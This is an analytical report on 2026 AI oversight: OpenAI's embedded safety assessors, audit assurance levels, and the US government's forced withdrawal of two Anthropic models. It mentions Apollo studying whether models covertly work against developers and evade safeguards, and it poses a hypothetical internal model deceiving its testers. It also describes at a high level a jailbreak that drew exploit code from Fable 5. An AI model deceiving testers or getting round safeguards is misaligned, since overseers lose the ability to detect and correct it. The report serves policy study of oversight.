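OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz quotes much of the announcement in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The programme has four assessors, all research organisations that study AI models:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, on agreed claims, models and periods |
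| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), including what OpenAI's tests may have missed | One training run, with a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring still to be agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor training runs and fix unwanted behaviour | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

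Goodfire's role is closer to technical help than to independent review, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed published terms. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also read selected tests, many records of earlier runs and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. They may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI approves the individual staff members. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

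Apollo's access depends more on people, and it may speak only to staff whom OpenAI has selected, although it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not just because it is unfavourable. Its terms with Apollo also include a similar rule for redactions, which Charnock and colleagues had proposed.

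Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, and the records for that week are outside the agreed period. Apollo then needs OpenAI's confirmation to publish this. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't reveal what the engineer said.

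Some delay in publication is reasonable when a finding would help attackers. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published principles for assessors in September, including time to fix problems before publication.

### Is this "employee-like access"?

After Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI's outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". McCandlish says that METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were separate from Anthropic's pledge. Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable to" an employee's.

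Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* also reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the employee can't raise a concern discreetly.

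Employees may already be nervous about talking to outsiders. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly.

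Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve assessors and choose whom they interview. It also notes that OpenAI described METR's remit as narrower than what METR had proposed in October. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He still thinks the projects are worth doing and the assessors are well chosen.

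OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presented the programme as part of its commitments under a White House accord on superintelligence.

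These replies defend the programme as a first step, but they don't show that it matches what Altman promised. OpenAI does have a good reason to be careful, because assessors also work for its competitors. METR had finished its work at Anthropic less than three weeks before the announcement. A company might reasonably hesitate to let assessors read all its internal messages, but it could still give them access to the channels where staff discuss safety.

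Assessors with more access also need more people to review the material, and access to Slack would add a lot to read. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

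### How much confidence do these reviews justify?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how far readers can rely on an audit. Its many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the best practice at the time and recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

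METR's work at Anthropic seems to fall between levels 1 and 2. METR used extensive internal data to answer a question about the whole company, but it covered only one source of risk and relied on Anthropic to supply the data. If Anthropic had left out unfavorable results without saying so, METR might not have noticed.

OpenAI's programme looks closer to level 1. Access to training records and unreleased models points toward level 2, but each project covers only particular models, one training run or one set of tests. A possible follow-up by Transluce in early 2027 would move the programme higher, because OpenAI and Transluce intend the follow-up to cover how test results inform release decisions. These placements are rough, since most of OpenAI's assessors have barely started.

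Brundage and colleagues also want audits to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, because a change to a model can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. This is a problem for short visits, since OpenAI may be using different models by the time Transluce has written up its six weeks of work.

### "Soft pressure" to stay welcome

Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in autumn 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so the companies will keep working with them. Jefferson Public Radio reported the testimony in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

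METR is funded by donations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it can't study an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access, and there are few such developers. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and says they have given it access and free use of their models. Because its purpose is to understand frontier AI, METR would lose a lot if two or three of them stopped giving it access. Transluce is in a similar position because it will publish its first report to the same company with which it is still negotiating the details of its larger assessment in 2027.

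METR's record is fairly reassuring. It criticised Anthropic's February report in May, and Anthropic still invited it back in August. METR then said that Anthropic had understated its acceleration, and OpenAI announced METR as an assessor eleven days later. But pressure of this kind would show up mainly in unasked questions and softened wording, which readers of the final report can't see. Saurous's admission is valuable partly because outsiders would have had trouble proving it.

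Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods when people move between auditors and companies. These measures would help with conflicts of interest over money and jobs, but less with auditors' dependence on companies for access, because a company could still decline to invite an auditor back. A panel advising California's governor has suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself, which would address that dependence more directly.

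### When the company ignores the finding

If an assessor reports a danger and the company does nothing, training continues and any planned release goes ahead. The company therefore loses nothing by delaying its response unless someone else steps in.

Publication is the assessor's main tool. METR's November report drew wide coverage, and McCandlish responded the same day, but he accepted many of its conclusions, so the report was a weak test of publication's influence. Publication works less well when the company controls the evidence, because the company can dispute a finding while the proof stays redacted.

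Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which can hold back a release. The committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, so it won't have to rely only on OpenAI's staff.

Suppose Transluce finds that a model used only inside OpenAI deceives its testers and that the company's own tests miss it. OpenAI's staff disagree and keep using the model. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so the public report would have to omit the finding. Transluce could disclose that the restriction had affected its conclusions, but that might alarm readers without telling them what was wrong. Only the committee would have the details, and if it decided not to act, nobody outside would know about the decision.

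This restriction matters most for internal use, because OpenAI's worst known incident happened before the models involved were released. A narrower rule could let OpenAI remove technical details but not the fact that an assessor found a serious problem and the company rejected the finding.

An assessor can also end the relationship and explain why. This would probably get attention once, as the resignations from Axon's ethics board did. But the assessor would lose its access, and OpenAI could still name three other organisations in its announcements.

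## The forced withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

When the US government forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, no independent body was responsible for checking whether the order was justified. Outside assessors, by contrast, see some of the evidence before a company decides whether to follow their advice. The government lifted the order after 18 days, when a petition to the UN Ombudsperson would still have been in its first stage.

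### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was meant for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend software against attack.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

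On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic. He said that "until further notice" the company needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and that it faced civil and criminal penalties if it didn't comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

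| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the letter and suspends both models that evening |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress send Lutnick twelve questions |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
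| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

More than 100 companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic's foreign employees could also use it again. But Fable 5 stayed offline, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

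### Two accounts of the same bypass

The letters establish what the government restricted, when, and under which laws. They don't establish why, because Lutnick gave no factual basis for the order on 12 June. The explanations come from people with a stake in the dispute:

| Question | Government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | It made a cyber weapon usable | It exposed minor flaws that weaker models could also find |
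| What happened before the order? | Officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, and it refused | Officials offered only verbal evidence of a narrow problem |
| Who assessed the danger? | The government did, independently | Anthropic tested other models and found nothing unique to Fable 5 |

The government's version comes partly from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, whose remarks appear in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). An unnamed White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic does not mention a request to withdraw the model in either of its two public statements about the order.

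In July, members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. After reports that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026) but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done one, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department.

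Anthropic gave more detailed evidence, naming eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, that it said could all write the same exploit. This suggests that the demonstration gave attackers little new help. It doesn't show whether a skilled attacker could have extended the technique to do something worse, which an independent tester would have wanted to try. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any of Mythos's unique abilities.

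Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, described the model finding minor vulnerabilities but did not mention the exploit code. Anthropic mentioned the code only in a later account. The omission matters little if Haiku could write the same code, but it is a reason not to rely on the developer alone for the facts.

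Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but refuses harmless requests more often. Officials could argue that the order got a real weakness fixed, while Anthropic could argue that it had made its product worse to stop something any rival's model would do. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, which, if right, makes the shutdown harder to explain.

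Officials may have had another reason for forcing the withdrawal. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with it.

### A licence requirement by private letter

Export controls normally restrict the transfer of goods, software and technical information to foreigners. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that takes effect immediately and requires the company to get a licence for a particular kind of transfer. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

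Lutnick relied on a rule about items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for the concern, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But the firm knew of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person.

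It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. A user in Toronto who sends a prompt to a server in the United States receives an answer but not the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

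The government could reply in at least two ways. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled information, for instance if they help someone build a cyber weapon. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that a foreign company could copy a model's abilities by training its own model on enough of the answers. The essay finds this argument weak, because the department doesn't treat the mere possibility of access to technology as a transfer.

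Anthropic would have had trouble getting a court to weigh these arguments quickly. Federal agencies usually have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires public comment on new rules and lets judges strike down arbitrary decisions. The export control statute (text on GovInfo) exempts most of the department's work under it from both. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on procedure, recommended repealing a similar exemption in an earlier law. Companies can still argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but that is harder than showing a decision was unreasonable.

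The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, while the case was still undecided.

Anthropic negotiated instead. It needed the officials' cooperation to get its models back, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a long fight would have been expensive even if it had won.

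The government's internal safeguards were also weak. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said that "is informed" letters don't need their formal approval. Lutnick could therefore impose the restriction with less outside scrutiny than a licence application from Anthropic would have received.

### How the order measures up as due process

| Element | What Anthropic received |
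|---|---|
| Notice | About 90 minutes to comply, after what officials describe as hours of requests |
| Reasons | Legal citations in the letter and some evidence given verbally |
| Hearing | None before the order, then meetings with officials |
| Impartial reviewer | None, since the department that issued the order also decided when to lift it |
| Effective remedy | The models came back in 18 days, with no finding on whether the order was justified |

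Anthropic had to work out the case against it while its models were already offline, unlike the manufacturer of the drug Makena. It wrote that it had reviewed a report "that we believe is the basis" of the order. This resembles the "speculative lawyering" that petitioners' lawyers complained of at the UN.

The lack of reasons also weakened the later steps. Anthropic couldn't know what would satisfy the government until officials told it, and it had no published standard to hold them to. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter from two Democrats and two Republicans, asked Lutnick for the criteria for restoring access and who would apply them. It also asked whether Anthropic had seen the factual basis for the order and had a chance to fix the problem before it was issued.

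The remedy worked, at least for Anthropic, and was probably quicker than a lawsuit would have been. But the company got it by bargaining. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Lutnick's final letter recorded Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity. Some of these promises may be sensible, but a smaller developer with less to offer might have waited longer, and customers such as Legion had no part in the talks.

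### The case for acting first

A government can't take back a capability once an adversary has it. Hoefer argues that officials may reasonably act before they are certain if waiting could lead to irreversible harm. A hearing with a few weeks' notice would give anyone who knew the bypass a few weeks to use it, and publishing detailed reasons might teach it to others. Officials may also have intelligence they can't share with the company.

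These arguments justify switching a model off before a review but not skipping the review, because once the model is offline, reviewing the decision no longer gives attackers extra time. Secrecy is a reason to choose reviewers with security clearance. The UN's Ombudspersons, for example, arranged access to classified material.

A reviewer would still need to know what justifies restricting a model. Hoefer distinguishes two tests. Under the first, the government restricts a model only if the model adds materially to what an adversary can already do. Under the second, it restricts any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's comparison with eight other models is a strong defence under the first test but nearly irrelevant under the second. The second test is easier to apply because officials don't have to survey rival models, but it could cover almost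 every frontier model. If the law doesn't specify which test to use, a panel would be making policy while appearing only to check facts.

### Reforms proposed after the shutdown

Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block models that a third-party assessment found unacceptably risky, with safeguards against arbitrary or political decisions. The June order forced the withdrawal of both models without such an assessment or safeguards.

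The Atlantic Council proposes that the Commerce Department publish which abilities trigger a review, when a bypass becomes an emergency, what notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Congress would then write these criteria into law. CAISI would do the safety reviews, and Kessler's bureau could restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI. Before suspending a widely used model, the government would have to find "broad, ongoing harm" in writing and notify four congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

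The written finding is the most useful part, because officials would have to commit to a reason that others could later check. Requiring a finding of ongoing harm may be too demanding, though. If Amazon's researchers had discovered a truly dangerous bypass before any attacker did, there would have been no ongoing harm. The 30-day limit also would not have shortened the 18-day shutdown.

CAISI has more relevant expertise than the export control bureau, but it answers to the same secretary, lacks a confirmed director and is short of money. The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may share less with CAISI if their disclosures can lead to a ban, so the council wants review thresholds that don't depend on what companies volunteer.

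Others asked for less. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called on the department to explain the threat, what would resolve it and whether other models might face the same treatment. Mayer Brown suggested that the department could publish the technical thresholds in a temporary category of its control list, so that they would apply to every developer.

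Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily they could discover it. A reviewer could use such a scale, but the companies whose models are under review shouldn't make the final decisions on scoring.

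Kessler was unenthusiastic about further rules. He told Congress that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

### What a panel could have changed in a week

The UN Ombudsperson's cases averaged 10.6 months, about eighteen times as long as this shutdown. To be useful, a review would have to finish within days, or begin after the order and run while the order stays in force.

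Suppose Congress had already created a panel of three experts with security clearance, who could recommend an outcome but not impose it. The order still takes effect on 12 June, but by the next evening Lutnick has to give the panel Amazon's report and his written reasons, and give Anthropic a version it can answer. The panel has seven days to make its recommendation.

The panel might have started with Mythos 5. The reported bypass defeated Fable's safeguards, but Mythos's users were trusted organisations that already had access to the abilities those safeguards blocked, so the bypass was a poor reason to cut them off. If the real worry was a China-linked group, Lutnick would have had to tell the panel. Otherwise, the panel could have recommended on the second or third day that the approved US organisations get Mythos 5 back. Those organisations waited two weeks, and some of them were defending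 critical infrastructure.

The panel could also have addressed early on whether Anthropic's foreign employees should keep their access. Rozenshtein warned that banning them might exclude some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

Reviewing Fable 5 would have taken longer. The panel's testers could have repeated Amazon's technique, tried it on weaker models and then tried to produce something more dangerous with it. If the results were nothing that other public models couldn't produce, the panel could have recommended restoring Fable on day seven. If the testers produced working attacks on well-defended systems, the panel could have advised keeping the model offline until the new filter was ready, and Anthropic's claim of a misunderstanding would have looked much weaker.

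A week is a short time, as the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in found, but this panel would only have to test one technique rather than reconstruct a whole incident.

Lutnick could have rejected the advice, but he would then have been negotiating with a company whose position was supported by an independent finding. Other developers would have learned from a short public version of the finding roughly what the government considered an emergency.

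### If the secretary does nothing

The panel's influence would depend heavily on what happened if Lutnick left its report unanswered. Say it recommends restoring Fable 5 on day seven:

| Default | If the danger was exaggerated | If the danger was real |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 returns | Users lose seven days | Attackers can use the bypass, and some of the damage is permanent |
| Fable 5 stays offline | Users lose 18 days, or however long the government takes | Attackers get nothing from Fable 5 |

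Losing access also does some lasting harm, for instance if defenders miss a weakness they would have found with the model, but a successful attack could be far worse. Suppose the attack would do as much harm as 1,000 days without Fable 5, and that the second default would keep the model offline for another 11 days. Restoring it is then the better choice only if the chance that the panel has missed a real danger is below about 1.1 per cent (11 divided by 1,011). If the attack would do only as much harm as 100 days without the model, the limit rises to about 10 per cent.

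Those numbers seem to support keeping the model offline, but they change if the government can hold back the report. With the higher cost of attack and a year-long shutdown, the limit is about 26 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that Lutnick stays silent even when the danger is real. In practice, a secretary who believed the model was dangerous could reject the recommendation, so the model would return mainly when nobody would defend the order in writing. Restoring the model by default therefore looks better, as long as the secretary has a few days to respond and can keep it offline by signing written reasons. A rule as demanding as the UN's reverse consensus would be too risky here, because a panel's mistake could put a dangerous model back online over the government's objection.

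### The Pentagon's case, which did go to court

When Lutnick's letter arrived, Anthropic had already been suing the Defense Department for three months. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, President Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can bar a supplier from defence work, and issued formal designations in early March under two statutes.

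Anthropic challenged both on 9 March, in different courts:

| | Federal district court, California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Does the statute require bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Could the Pentagon skip notice and a chance to respond? | No, this breached due process | Yes, it made no difference to the result |
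| Result | The court set the designation aside | The designation stands |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was able to review the government's reasons. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a four-page memo as the whole rationale, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic could access its models after the Pentagon had installed them, which the government later backed away from. The judge concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them.

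That came six months after Hegseth's announcement. An advisory panel with a right to see the memo could probably have found the same weaknesses in days, though only a court could have set the designation aside.

The D.C. Circuit considered a broader statute. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority did not dispute the California court's conclusions under the other statute. It thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would train Claude to refuse military tasks. The dissenting judge thought this statute also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

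In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic says the majority excused the missing procedure because it "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The same reasoning would make an advisory panel pointless whenever an official has already decided. But if Anthropic had been able to respond first, it could have corrected the claim about access before the Pentagon relied on it. Hegseth might have gone ahead anyway, but he would have had to rely on the remaining grounds.

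On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had decided first and found its reasons later (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in the executive's favour three times since 2018. The court appears not to have decided by early December 2026. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work.

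## Bodies that advise governments on AI in the United States, the European Union and California

Governments were already arranging expert advice on AI models when the US Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline on 12 June 2026. The European Commission had appointed a panel of 60 independent experts on 1 June, and President Trump had signed an order on testing new models on 2 June. In November, California's government proposed licensed auditors and a power to shut models down in an emergency.

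| | United States | European Union | California (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Government testers | A panel of 60 experts | Auditors licensed by the state |
| Who decides | The developer, at least formally | The European Commission | State officials, subject to a court |
| What the decision-maker can do | Release the model or hold it back | Have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Order an immediate shutdown |
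| Status in early December 2026 | Running on unpublished terms | In force since August | Needs new legislation |

### Thirty days' access, if the developer agrees

In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump told officials to design a voluntary framework for frontier models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer can ask the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The developer can also choose those partners together with officials. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, helped by a classified testing process.

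Trump included a clause stating that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing. According to Lawfare, an earlier draft had the same disclaimer, but the access period was later cut from 90 days to 30. Just Security notes that the order doesn't expressly state what the access is for. Testers who find a danger can presumably warn the developer, but the order gives them no power to stop the release.

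The order doesn't mention CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. It only requires officials to consult the department through CAISI's parent institute. Yet CAISI has tested models under voluntary agreements with five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). Hatheway doubts CAISI's independence because it describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

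Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's order. HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* describes a centre with $10 million a year and no permanent head. One director lasted a few days in April and the next resigned after a few months. Staff now report informally to a White House office, and critics worry that this could let officials alter or mute the findings.

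The centre still publishes some general guidance. With two security agencies, it has issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. (The centre has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its job is the same.) But to learn whether a particular developer ignored a warning, the public needs to see the reports on individual models.

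### What the government won't publish

Officials finished the framework in early August and decided not to release it. The tests and the threshold for covering a model are classified, but the framework itself isn't. An official quoted by The Next Web said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Some of the contents have leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It has no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies the White House hasn't briefed may not join because they know too little about the framework.

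In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a participating developer may share its models with foreign governments.

Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry test with CAISI, gives a good reason to keep the test questions secret. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, he says that models learn widely distributed tests, so a government needs tests that no model has seen. This doesn't justify withholding the review procedure, because a developer could know who reviews its model, how long the review takes and whom to ask for reasons without learning any of the questions.

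### Licensing without a licence

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner makes the fullest case that the voluntary framework is voluntary only in name. Conner argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that the steps together amount to one.

The main evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 after the government had forced Anthropic's models offline. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said officials had asked for this. Sam Altman called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

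Conner's think tank often criticizes Trump, but the president's opponents aren't the only ones who hold this view. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, *What Should Be Done* (2026), also describes a de facto system of approval before release, which its author had predicted when Trump signed the order. By contrast, CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes a timid measure that became weaker during drafting. That is a fair reading of the text, but it doesn't account for how a developer would read the order after watching a competitor lose two models overnight.

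Nobody can show that the government would have acted against OpenAI if the company had refused, but Conner seems right about the pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a warning has little force when no order will ever follow. This implies that a warning has more force when an order might follow, and in this case one had followed two weeks earlier.

Calling this "licensing" may be too generous, because an applicant for a licence normally gets published criteria, a decision, and a way to contest a refusal. OpenAI had nothing to contest because it had officially agreed to a request, and Trump's order creates no rights enforceable in court. The 12-day wait was short, but a less well-connected developer might have waited longer and would have had no better procedure.

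Conner fears that a president could use such a system to hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's, or to give one political party early access. These abuses are hypothetical, and Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, perhaps including Anthropic's in June. Conner wants Congress to define a temporary power instead, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

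### A mandatory test that cannot stop a release

OpenAI published its own plan on the day Trump signed the order. It wants Congress to make CAISI permanent and, once CAISI is ready, to require it to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

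Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviews the plan clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan concludes that "mandatory" in the plan means something closer to "advisory", and compares the arrangement to a well-funded government red team with a disclosure rule. Khan thinks publicity before a release and liability after it are a workable combination for most risks. They are weakest against catastrophes, because a lawsuit can't undo the harm.

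Khan objects more strongly to the deadline. Suppose CAISI has two teams, each evaluation takes a team 20 days, the legal limit is 30 days, and three developers submit models on the same day. The third evaluation can't start until day 20 and won't finish until day 40, but the developer can release that model on day 30. Evaluations are therefore most likely to run past the deadline when developers submit several powerful models at once. Developers might also learn to submit their models at busy times.

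A new drug, by comparison, stays off the market until the FDA acts. The same default for AI would have a serious drawback, because a small agency could block a product just by being slow, and an official with a grudge could delay it on purpose. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. In the example, ten extra days would be enough, and the developer would still know the latest possible date. The law would also have to pause the time limit while a developer was late with its answers.

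Funding matters as much as the wording. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current funding, but Khan still expects trouble hiring experts and setting up classified computers. Because there are only about five frontier developers, Khan thinks it might be quicker for the government to do all the assessments than to build up the market of private assessors that OpenAI proposes. OpenAI also wants CAISI to develop its methods with the companies it would be testing. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise but wants it to keep the final say over the methods and publish them.

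A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November goes further. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a review by the NSA lasting 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension:

| | Trump's order | OpenAI's plan | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers submit their models? | No | Yes, the most capable ones | Yes, if covered |
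| Must they follow the advice? | No | No, but they must publish their response | Generally yes |
| What if the testers run out of time? | The developer can release | The developer can release | The developer can release |

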